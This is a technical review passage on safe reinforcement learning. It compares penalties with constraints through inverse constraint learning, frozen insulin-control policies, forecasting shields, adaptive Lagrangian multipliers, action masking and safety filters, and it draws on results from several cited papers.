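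Knowing about the limit only partly solves the problem. Under the limit, the policy chooses the better action 75% of the time for any reward difference of 1.10 or more, so a learner that accounts for the limit could infer a difference of 2 or of 5. Without the limit, a difference of 5 would make the policy choose the better action 99% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under an entropy bonus, the inferred rewards generalize to all limits and to a neighborhood of new dynamics only if the learner can identify the reward up to a constant. Restricting the kinds of reward the learner considers can make this possible.

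In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiment, which had 36 cells and two restricted areas, the two approaches performed fairly similarly in training. When the learners could assign a separate reward to every cell, the one that ignored the constraints produced a policy that scored 0.010 below the expert under the original limits, and the one that included them almost matched the expert. The researchers then removed the limits and trained new policies on the inferred rewards. The shortfall was 0.59 for the learner that had ignored the constraints and 0.0017 for the other. When the learners could assign rewards only to the boundary cells, which satisfied the researchers' condition for identifying the reward, the learner that included the constraints had almost no shortfall in either setting.

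### Dynamics hidden in the learned constraint

An inferred cost can also fail when the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues give an example with a soft limit, simplified here by leaving out discounting. A shortcut has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, so the expert avoids it. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to rule out the shortcut in the source environment. In the target environment, the move onto the shortcut succeeds only 90% of the time. The inferred expected cost is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within the limit, so the new policy takes the shortcut even though the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the limit. Under a soft limit the size of the inferred cost matters, and the expert's behavior gives only a lower bound on it, just as it did for the correction.

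Yue and colleagues conclude that an inferred cost still transfers better under soft limits, because the formula for how its totals change has no term for the change in reward, r′ − r. This holds for the direct effect of the change in reward, but the formula also includes the target expert's policy, which a change in reward can alter.

They also bound how well an inferred cost preserves optimal behavior when the true cost stays the same. The bound concerns the truly optimal target policy, and how far it falls short of the best possible score when the inferred cost replaces the true one. In the proof of their Theorem 5.7, this shortfall is at most

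(d sin θ + √(2ε₁/σ))² / (2η).

Here d is the error in the inferred cost, and θ is an angle that measures how much the dynamics differ, with θ = 0 when they are the same. ε₁ is the shortfall with the target's rewards but the source's dynamics, and σ and η are constants of the problem. The result assumes an entropy bonus and a policy that visits every permitted state reasonably often. It also scores policies with the target's multiplier, so it assumes that somebody has already found that multiplier. I doubt the bound is informative in practice, because σ contains the factor 1/(|S||A|^(2+1/(1−γ))), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With the 49 cells, eight moves and γ of 0.7 in Yue and colleagues' gridworlds, that factor is about one in 3.2 million, so ε₁ would have to be tiny.

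Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, raise a more basic objection. Suppose an expert drives through a forest without hitting any trees. The true constraint is the set of places where trees stand. But the expert also never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as one meter from a tree at high speed. Control theorists call the set of all such states, including the crashes themselves, the *backward reachable tube*. Qadri and colleagues prove that "avoid the trees" and "avoid the tube" have exactly the same optimal policies, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish between them. They also prove that an idealized constraint learner recovers the tube. The learner compares where an unconstrained policy goes with where the expert goes, and it forbids every state that the expert never enters. (The proof requires an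 expert whose behavior is varied enough to reach every safe state.)

The tube depends on the vehicle. A car heading for a wall at 20 meters per second needs 50 meters to stop if it can brake at 4 meters per second squared, and 25 meters if it can brake at 8. A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes can therefore forbid being within 50 meters of a wall at that speed. For the car with strong brakes, this constraint is safe but stricter than necessary, and in a narrow street it might leave no permitted route.

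Qadri and colleagues tested the first part of this with a simulated car avoiding a circular obstacle. They learned one constraint from an agile version of the car and another from a version with less than half the control over its speed and steering, using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. Each learned constraint resembled the tube they computed separately for that version, and the constraint was larger for the less agile car. They derived the consequences for transfer mathematically and didn't train either car with the other's constraint. The objection applies equally to a correction learned from the same demonstrations, so it isn't a reason to use a penalty instead.

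Moving a constraint from an agile system to a less agile one causes fewer problems, as long as the designer trains a new policy. If the car with weak brakes is trained under the strong-braked car's constraint, it will learn to start braking at 50 meters, because braking later would take it into the forbidden region. A shield that blocked only the states this constraint forbids would step in at 25 meters, too late for that car to stop. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of those constraints forbid. The resulting constraint should match the location of the trees more closely.

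## Safe reinforcement learning on unseen patients and unseen tasks

The experiments on inferred rules trained a new policy in every target environment, which isn't always possible. An insulin controller can't learn by trial and error on each new patient, so each patient gets the policy as it was trained. Diabetes is therefore a natural subject for testing frozen policies. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports such a test of eight algorithms that train under a limit on cost.

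The simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, or type 2, in which the body makes some but responds to it weakly. The type 2 patients either use an insulin pump or don't. Every five minutes the policy reads 14 numbers, such as the glucose sensor's reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal, and it recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. The 14 numbers don't include how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food.

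For each combination of diabetes type and age group, Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained a policy on a single patient, in one-day episodes. Cost builds up when glucose falls below 70 or rises above 180 mg/dL, and the limit was 100 per episode. They then froze the policies and ran them for seven simulated days on nine patients not used in training. The scores for the training patient also appear to cover seven days, so the differences below reflect the change of patient and not the longer episodes. The main measure is *time in range*, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180. The risk index rises as glucose levels become more dangerous.

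| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training and unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Takes the best small policy step that keeps an approximation of the cost within the limit | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1, 5.7 |
| RCPO | Subtracts a learned multiplier times the cost from the reward | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7, 6.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Learns a multiplier and discourages large changes in action probabilities | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1, 6.2 |
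| TRPO-Lag | Learns a multiplier and keeps each new policy within a set KL divergence of the last | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8, 6.6 |
| FOCOPS | Works out the best permitted policy near the current one, then fits the network to it | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5, 6.3 |
| CUP | Improves reward, then moves the policy back toward the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3, 5.9 |
| CRPO | Improves reward while cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it isn't | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1, 6.1 |
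| PCPO | Improves reward, then projects the policy onto the permitted set | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3, 20.0 |

PCPO never learned to control glucose, even in the patient it trained on. On the training patient, the other seven algorithms all averaged more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5, which Kwon, Lamp and Feng give as examples of safe control. On the unseen patients, their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and none of them reached either level. These clinical measures are different from the cost that training limited, so they don't show how far the policies exceeded the cost limit of 100.

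A policy could fail like this if it learned from its training patient that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. At a reading of 240, it would give three units to reach 120. In a patient whose glucose falls by 60 per unit, the same dose would lower it to 60, which is dangerously low. The policy's network takes only the current 14 numbers as input and was trained on only one patient, so little in its training would have taught it to tell patients apart. The limit of 100 can't correct the dose because, like the frozen vehicle's speed limit, it was part of the training problem.

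### Seven algorithms and three seeds

The loss of about ten points is much larger than the differences between algorithms. On the unseen patients, the seven algorithms that worked ended within 3.6 points of each other. Each average comes from three seeds, and the typical standard deviation between seeds was about 3.1 points. If all seven algorithms were equally good, their three-seed averages would vary with a standard deviation of 3.1/√3, or about 1.8 points. The observed standard deviation of the averages is 1.3 points, so the ranking could easily be noise.

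RCPO started with a lower time in range than CPO and finished with the lowest of the seven, so its smaller loss (8.9 points against 10.6) is not a sign of robustness.

Learning a multiplier made no visible difference either. The five algorithms that learn one (FOCOPS, CUP and the three whose descriptions mention it) averaged 75.4% on unseen patients, while CPO and CRPO, which don't, averaged 75.6%.

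These results don't show whether a penalty would have done better or worse, because Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained no agent with a fixed penalty on cost and none on reward alone. Their experiment only compares ways of enforcing constraints. Even an agent trained on reward alone wouldn't have been a clean baseline, because the reward already credits an action for lowering the patient's predicted risk over the next two hours. All eight algorithms therefore had a fixed penalty on risk in the reward and a limit on a closely related cost.

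The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on the same simulator. For each training patient, a researcher would tune a fixed coefficient until the penalized policy had the same reward and cost as the constrained one, then run both policies on the nine unseen patients. If results vary across seeds as much as they did here, roughly 16 runs of each method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

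### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon, Lamp and Feng left the policies unchanged and added a shield that they switched on only after training. At each step, the shield takes the insulin doses to which the policy assigns the highest probability and pairs each with every possible meal size. A second network, which uses recent readings to adapt to the patient, forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. If the forecast drops below 80 or climbs too close to 180, the shield makes that action less likely. When glucose is already below 60, the shield steers the policy toward 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from insulin.

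The shield makes the actions it flags less likely but still possible. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of their probability before rescaling, which cuts their odds by a factor of about 150 to 3 million. Kwon, Lamp and Feng chose the amount to subtract for each algorithm using validation data.

The threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in the two hours with probability at most α, then an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. Their typical error in the main accuracy test was 4.4 mg/dL, less than half the margin. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average error was about 13 for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 for children with it, so the guarantee offers very little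 assurance for those children.

The shield still helped a lot. On unseen patients, it raised CPO's time in range by 4.7 points for type 1 diabetes, 13.5 for type 2 with a pump and 5.2 for type 2 without one. It raised RCPO's by 6.9, 12.7 and 0.9 points. The average gain was 7.8 points for CPO, which had lost 10.6, and 6.9 for RCPO, which had lost 8.9. RCPO's gain for type 2 with a pump was less reliable, as its time in range with the shield on still had a standard deviation of more than 10 points between seeds. In patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms, possibly because the rescue meals raise it abruptly.

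A simpler shield with fixed rules often did harm. With PPO-Lag and type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4. The forecasting shield cut low-glucose events to 4.0%, with high-glucose events at 2.4%. However, a test run that took 11 seconds with PPO-Lag alone took 32 with the fixed rules and 434 with the forecasts, which may be tolerable when the policy acts only every five minutes.

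The shield only reweights the policy's own proposals, so it can't fix a bad policy. PCPO gained at most 2.9 points in any of the three conditions. The shield doesn't require a policy trained under a constraint, so a designer could attach it to a penalized policy just as easily.

### A multiplier that keeps changing after training

The shield in effect applies a fixed penalty to every action it flags, regardless of what has happened to the patient so far. A-Lag, the deployment-time multiplier method that Kwon and colleagues use in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changes the same kind of probabilities, but its penalty changes with the costs the agent has incurred.

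The network underneath is a transformer that learned to imitate a teacher. The teacher searches for a hidden goal or speed limit while its cost budget allows, and then does as well as it can with what is left. At deployment the weights stay frozen, and the network adapts to an unseen task only through the record of its earlier episodes, which it receives as input. One part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a. If π(a) is the probability that the frozen network gives to an action, A-Lag acts with probabilities proportional to

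π(a) × exp(−λĉ(a)).

After each episode it updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + η × (episode cost − budget)/B_max,

where η is the step size and B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. The multiplier can't fall below zero or rise above a ceiling, λ_max, and it starts again from zero in each deployment.

In DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, η and λ_max are both 1 and B_max is 15. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 11. The multiplier rises to 6/15 = 0.4. If the network was equally likely to choose an action with a predicted cost of 2 and one with a predicted cost of 0, it now chooses the first 31% of the time. If the next episode costs 2, the multiplier falls to 0.2 and that share rises to 40%.

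Kwon and colleagues prove that, for any fixed λ, the reweighted policy uniquely minimizes the sum of its KL divergence from the frozen policy and λ times its expected predicted cost. Holding λ constant at deployment therefore applies a fixed penalty, while updating λ gives a Lagrangian method with the budget as its constraint. Both use the same trained weights, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of a penalty and a constraint on unseen tasks.

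They tested both versions in five environments. In DarkRoom, goals and obstacles tended to be near the center in training and near the edges in the test. PointGoal and CarGoal have the same shift, and their robots can't sense a hazard until they touch it. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with a hidden speed limit, and the test used limits that hadn't occurred in training. Returns in the table are averages over the last three episodes of a deployment, except in PointGoal and CarGoal, where they are the share of those episodes in which the robot reached the goal. The other columns cover all episodes.

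| Environment and fixed λ | Return, fixed | Return, adaptive | Mean cost, fixed | Mean cost, adaptive | Over budget, fixed | Over budget, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom, 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal, 1 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal, 0.3 | 0.484 | 0.461 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.3 | 220.8 | 218.5 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
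| Ant, 10 | 274.4 | 286.4 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier had a lower mean cost than the fixed one in four of the five environments, but the comparison didn't control for the size of the penalty. Kwon and colleagues chose each fixed value on training tasks to minimize violations without a clear loss of return. On those tasks the adaptive multiplier peaked, on average, at between a quarter and a half of λ_max. In CarGoal, where λ_max is 10, that is roughly ten times the fixed value of 0.3, and the larger penalty alone could explain the lower cost and lower return there. The adaptive multiplier was also larger than the fixed one in PointGoal and HalfCheetah, and smaller in Ant, where it had the higher cost. Kwon and colleagues note that they didn't test a fixed multiplier of the same average size as the adaptive one.

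DarkRoom comes closest to such a test, because the two multipliers were of similar size. Return and mean cost were almost identical. The adaptive version went over budget slightly less often, and its average excess over the budget was 0.39 instead of 0.46. One would expect this if feedback moved the penalty toward the deployments that needed it, but the difference is small and comes from three seeds.

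A higher multiplier doesn't always lower the actual cost. The proof covers only the predicted cost of the next action, with the agent's history held fixed. A cautious action now leads to different situations later, and the network can't predict their cost. In Ant, switching the multiplier on raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08, mostly because of one of the three seeds.

In DarkRoom, the training data mattered more than the multiplier. When the teacher's demonstrations covered many budgets instead of only the largest, the share of test episodes in which A-Lag went over budget fell by 9.7 percentage points, although one seed barely changed. Turning on the multiplier lowered that share by only 2.9 points. Part of the benefit of varied budgets must come from the test also using varied budgets.

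### Fixed and learned multipliers during training

A-Lag does not test the choice of training method, since its network only imitates a teacher. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed and learned multipliers during training. They used four simulated tasks in which a small robot must move around, press buttons or push an object while avoiding collisions or staying within bounds, with a cost limit of 25. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed coefficients, using ten seeds per coefficient, and defined λ* as the coefficient at which the average cost crossed the limit. They then trained agents with a multiplier that the Lagrangian method adjusted to bring the cost toward the same limit.

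In the two simpler tasks, Circle1 and Goal1, both methods ended with about the same return and cost. In the other two, Button1 and Push1, the learned multiplier led to more reward. However, training on Push1 hadn't fully converged, and these results don't establish that learned multipliers have a general advantage. Spoor and colleagues leave that question to future work.

The two groups of agents reached similar results but behaved differently during training. The learned multiplier started near zero, so those agents first pursued reward at high cost and then reduced their cost toward the limit. The agents with a fixed λ* improved gradually and stayed more cautious throughout. The two groups must therefore have collected different experience, as with the vehicle that drove fast early in training.

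On Circle1 and Goal1, a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method were run with ten seeds each and ended with about the same reward and cost, which is most of what a matched comparison needs. Spoor and colleagues didn't run these agents in new layouts. Doing so without further training would show whether the two methods had produced different policies. The policies may already have differed in training despite their similar averages, so a researcher would first want to compare their actions state by state.

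Spoor and colleagues' results also show how hard it can be to find a matching coefficient. Cost and return both changed sharply with λ, and λ* differed from task to task. As they varied the cost limit, return rose with cost in almost a straight line. If the line were exactly straight, every point on it would have the same penalized return at one coefficient, as in the choice between the risky and the safe action. The nearly straight trade-off may therefore partly explain the sensitivity to λ. The scale of the rewards also matters, and Spoor and colleagues didn't standardize it across tasks.

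### When a multiplier overshoots

Learned multipliers can make cost oscillate around the limit, which affects any test of a frozen policy. In the standard update, the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. It rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes cost well below the limit before it has time to fall, and the cycle can start again.

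*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a method from control engineering to damp the swings. Its multiplier also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. In the paper's experiments on a standard set of safety tasks, this improved on the best earlier results.

Spoor and colleagues tried a version without the rate-of-change term and got mixed results. The table gives the share of training steps with a violation after the agent first reached the limit.

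| Task | Standard update | Damped update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

All four tasks used a single setting, so better tuning might have helped in Goal1 and Button1. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that both kinds of update still oscillate and break limits. The paper's own controller, designed to cancel out disturbances, reduced violations by 74% in the most favorable case.

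Because of these swings, it matters when training stops and the policy is frozen. In Circle1, an agent saved at a random point after first reaching the limit would have had a 45% chance of exceeding it, even in an unchanged environment. Spoor and colleagues suggest deploying the best policy seen during training instead of the last one. That is sensible in practice, but a researcher comparing this policy with a penalized one has to choose both by the same rule. Otherwise, a difference on new tasks might come from how each policy was chosen.

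### Staying where mistakes are harmless

The tests of the diabetes policies and A-Lag used new patients and new tasks. Another kind of shift keeps the task the same but disturbs the actions, as when a gust of wind pushes a robot sideways. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies policies trained with an entropy bonus and a penalty for breaking a safety constraint. It finds that this combination leads policies toward states where many safe actions remain available, and that they are then more robust to noise in their actions.

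For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal through either of two corridors, each ten steps long, and has three actions at every step. All three are safe in the wide corridor, but only two are safe in the narrow one, which runs beside a drop. Without an entropy bonus, the two corridors are equally good for a perfect policy, because it never falls.

With a bonus of weight τ, spreading probability evenly over n safe actions earns τ ln n per step. If τ is 0.1, the bonus over ten steps totals 0.1 × 10 × ln 3, or about 1.10, in the wide corridor and 0.1 × 10 × ln 2, or about 0.69, in the narrow one. The robot therefore takes the wide corridor unless the narrow one offers at least 0.41 more reward. If the policy is then frozen and a disturbance replaces one action in 20 with a random one, the chance of a fall in the narrow corridor is 1/20 × 1/3 at each step, or about 15% over ten steps, compared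 with zero in the wide corridor.

In this example, a constraint that forbids falling would give the same result as the penalty, as long as the agent also trains with the entropy bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that a penalized problem can approximate the constrained one arbitrarily closely. The robustness in the example comes from the entropy bonus, which both formulations can use.

The two differ if the penalty is too small for the bonus. Suppose the narrow corridor is the only way to the goal and a fall reduces the robot's total value by one unit. With τ = 0.1, the penalized policy steps over the edge about once in 44,000 steps. With τ = 0.5, it does so in 6% of steps, because the bonus for more varied behavior now outweighs the loss from occasional falls. A designer who raises the bonus to make the robot more robust would also have to raise the penalty, whereas a Lagrangian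 method with a low limit on falls would raise the multiplier automatically.

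## Masking forbidden actions or penalizing them, and removing the mask

Kwon, Lamp and Feng switched on their glucose shield only after training, so the policy had never relied on it. If a designer instead filters actions from the first training step, the policy never encounters the consequences of forbidden actions and may never learn to avoid them. A researcher can check this with a frozen-policy test, switching the filter off after training and observing what the network does alone.

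### What a mask does to the gradient

A policy that chooses from a list of actions usually gives each action a score, called a *logit*. A *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. An action mask replaces the logits of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as −100 million, which makes their probabilities practically zero.

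The mask also sets the gradient for those logits to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows this with four actions that start with equal logits. The first two rows below are from that example, in which the agent picks action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The third row applies the same formula to an agent that has no mask, picks the forbidden action 3 and receives a penalty of 1. Each entry gives the direction and relative size of the change in a logit.

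| Training step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, action 1 earns 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask on action 3, action 1 earns 1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| No mask, action 3 costs 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The penalty trains the network to give action 3 a low logit, whereas under the mask that logit gets no gradient. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training with a mask lowers the logit of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not the logit of a forbidden one. The network can therefore end up with a higher logit for a forbidden action than for a permitted but poor one.

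The two methods can still have the same optimum. A mask is a constraint with a limit of zero forbidden actions, and a large enough penalty has the same solution, as it did for the forbidden cell in the gridworld. In many games a forbidden move only wastes a turn, so even a penalty of zero leaves the best policy unchanged. (A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a penalized network can only approach this optimum.)

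Removing the mask lets the agent choose actions whose logits training never directly adjusted. Suppose an agent has to pick one square of a map, only two squares are permitted, and every square has its own logit, starting at 1. Masked training raises the better permitted square to 5 and lowers the other to −3. With the mask on, the agent picks the better square more than 99.9% of the time. The forbidden squares stay at 1, so when the mask is removed, the agent picks one of them 20% of the time on a 4×4 map, which has 14 of them, and 91% of the time on a 24×24 map, which has 574. In a real network the logits share weights, so the forbidden ones also drift as training changes the others, which makes the result harder to predict.

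### Harvesting resources without the mask

Huang and Ontañón ran this test in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it to base. Each action had eight parts, including the square of the unit to command, the type of order and its direction. The mask covered two of these parts, the unit to command and the unit to attack, so a masked agent could still give some invalid orders. Usually only two units were available to command. An agent choosing squares at random would pick one of them 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% of the time on the largest.

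Some agents trained with the mask and others with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action, using four random seeds per setting. The agents that trained with the mask were also evaluated without it. The table gives average returns and the number of times per game that the agent chose an invalid unit. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

| Map | Return, masked | Return, mask removed | Return, penalty of 0.01 | Invalid units, mask removed | Invalid units, penalty of 0.01 |
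|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 63.6 | 0.02 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 128.8 | 0.00 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 165.1 | 0.02 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 150.1 | 0.00 |

Without the mask, the agents could still harvest, keeping 84% of their return on the smallest map and 43% on the two largest. But they could no longer distinguish the units they could command from those they couldn't, and on the 16×16 map they spent most of the game issuing orders to invalid units. In μRTS such an order only wastes time, but if the mask had been blocking harmful actions, each of those choices would have been harmful.

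The results on the 4×4 map come close to the matched comparison that most of this literature lacks. The masked agents and those with a penalty of 0.01 both had a return of 40 in training. Without the mask, the masked agents fell to 33.5, while the penalized agents, which never had one, stayed at 40. Adding a mask to the penalized agents would hardly have changed their return, since they chose an invalid unit about once in 50 games. The 6.5-point gap therefore comes from a difference in what the two networks had learned, which the mask had hidden. However, neither group had found the optimum. Agents trained with a variant of masking reached 59.6 on this map because they learned to cross it for more resources.

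The return also depended on the size of the penalty. On the 4×4 map, it was 30.3 with no penalty, 30.0 with a penalty of 0.1, and zero with a penalty of 1.

On the larger maps, the penalized agents earned almost no return, averaging at most 1 point at any penalty, so there was little to compare. With a penalty of 0.01, they learned to avoid invalid units but hardly ever harvested anything. With no penalty on the 24×24 map, they chose an invalid unit 198 times per game. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of training on every map, while agents with a penalty of 0.01 on the 10×10 map needed 1.57%. (The paper's text gives 3.43%, but in its results table that figure is for a penalty of 1.) Huang and Ontañón conclude that masked agents without their mask still do much better than penalized ones. This is true of the three larger maps, where the penalized agents had failed to learn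 the task, but not of the smallest.

The variant that reached 59.6 is *naive* masking, in which the agent picks actions with the mask on but computes the gradient as if it were off. Each rewarded action then lowers the forbidden logits too, as in the first row of the gradient table. This might make the network less dependent on its mask, but Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents trained with standard masking. Naive masking also made the policy change much more abruptly between updates, and on the 24×24 map it took 49% of training to solve the task, compared with 18% for standard masking. In the full game, *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found standard masking clearly better.

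### Suppressing an action before the agent needs it

A penalized network has to learn when an action is forbidden, and it may instead learn that the action is bad everywhere. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem. For example, suppose an agent is in a long corridor with a staircase at the end. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its logit there. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, the logit also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

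Their proof assumes that the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features that all actions share and w_a is a list of weights for that action. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. With learning rate η, one training step changes the weights on average by

Δw_a = η × average over visited states of [π(a|s) A(s, a) φ(s)].

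If the action is invalid in every visited state and always worse than some valid one, its advantage there is always negative. In an unvisited state s\*, where the action is valid, its logit then changes by −κ, where

κ = η φ(s\*) · average over visited states of [π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)].

This is a decrease whenever the features of s\* overlap with the weighted average of the visited features. The changes to all n logits in a state add up to zero, so if they start out equal, the total that the softmax divides by can't fall below its initial value. It follows that

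π(a|s\*) ≤ e^(−K)/n,

where K is the sum of κ over all the steps so far. With 43 actions, the initial probability is 2.3%. By the time K reaches 5, it is at most 0.016%.

Zabounidis and colleagues call the suppression exponential, but the bound is exponential in K, not in the number of training steps. Each push is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so it weakens as that probability falls. If all states had identical features, the probability would fall roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, which is much slower than exponential decay. An entropy bonus keeps the probability above a floor, but the proven floor is too low to offer protection in practice. With an entropy weight of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the floor is e^(−10,000).

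One test used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. "Descend" is valid only on a ladder, after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. In agents trained without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed under 1% for more than 100 million. In masked agents it stayed between about 50% and 100%. In a second game, MiniHack, the probability of "open door" fell from 9% to below 0.1% without a mask. Craftax doesn't penalize invalid actions, which shows that suppression needs no penalty. Invalid actions only have to be worse than the alternatives, and a penalty would widen that gap.

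Agents relearned the suppressed action once they reached ladders often enough. After a billion steps, masked agents had only modestly higher returns, scoring 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with three kinds of network, compared with 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 for unmasked agents. But a policy frozen during the first 100 million frames would do badly at the first ladder it met, even if it had behaved well until then.

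Sharing features can make a penalized network avoid an action where it is needed, but under a mask it seems to cause the opposite error, raising the action's probability where it is forbidden. Training raises the logit of "descend" at ladders, the increase spreads to states without one, and the mask blocks the gradient that would correct it. Before the mask was applied to its output, the network gave "descend" a probability of about 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid. If someone removed the mask, the agent would presumably waste a large share of its turns trying to descend through solid floor.

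A more dramatic result in the same paper is weaker evidence. When Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the true mask with one predicted by the network, the return of ordinary masked agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Those agents had not been trained to predict masks, so the predicted mask could block useful actions as easily as invalid ones, which is a different test from simply switching the mask off.

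Their remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid while the true mask is on. When the predicted mask replaced the true one, the best-performing network scored 43.2, about the same as the 43.9 of an agent that had never had a mask. The network has learned which actions are valid, but it still needs the predicted mask to exclude the invalid ones.

### Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

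Masks suit a finite list of actions. For a continuous action such as setting a drone's thrust, designers often use a *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes an action and observes the results, or make it the last layer of the policy, so that gradients pass through it.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For A2C, whose policies sample their actions, every training update is also identical, so two networks trained one each way would still behave identically with the filter removed. The updates differ for TD3, whose policies are deterministic.

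In both designs, many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. Suppose a filter caps the vehicle's speed at 4. Proposals of 5, 12 and 50 all produce a speed of 4 and a reward of 32, so nothing in training favors one over another. A policy that happens to start by proposing 12 keeps proposing it, and if the filter is later removed, the vehicle drives at 12, faster than the 10 it would have learned with no limit.

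A common fix is to penalize the size of the correction, for example by w(x − 4)² for a proposal x above 4. As before, a squared penalty alone would leave the vehicle somewhat over the limit, but with the filter on, exceeding 4 gains nothing, so any positive w makes 4 the best proposal. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) makes the same argument for its drone controllers, but warns that in practice the result depends on the weight and is not guaranteed.

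Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the filter corrected an action during tests. When they trained with TD3 and made the filter part of the environment, penalizing corrections had very different effects on three tasks.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadrotor | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
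| Managing a building's energy | 17.2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty taught the network to propose safe actions more often, though it somewhat reduced return on the second. On the third, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, the penalty reduced return and led the network to propose safe actions less often. Judging by the intervention counts, most of these policies would probably behave differently without the filter, but Markgraf and colleagues never removed it.

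Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that an agent may come to depend on its safety filter, and that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on. Other researchers agree. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance, provided that the same filter runs at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in both phases critical, because the policy learns to cooperate with it. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, so safety depends on the filter by design. Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added one to a drone controller trained without it, the drone tracked its path poorly.

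### A hard override compared with a learned multiplier

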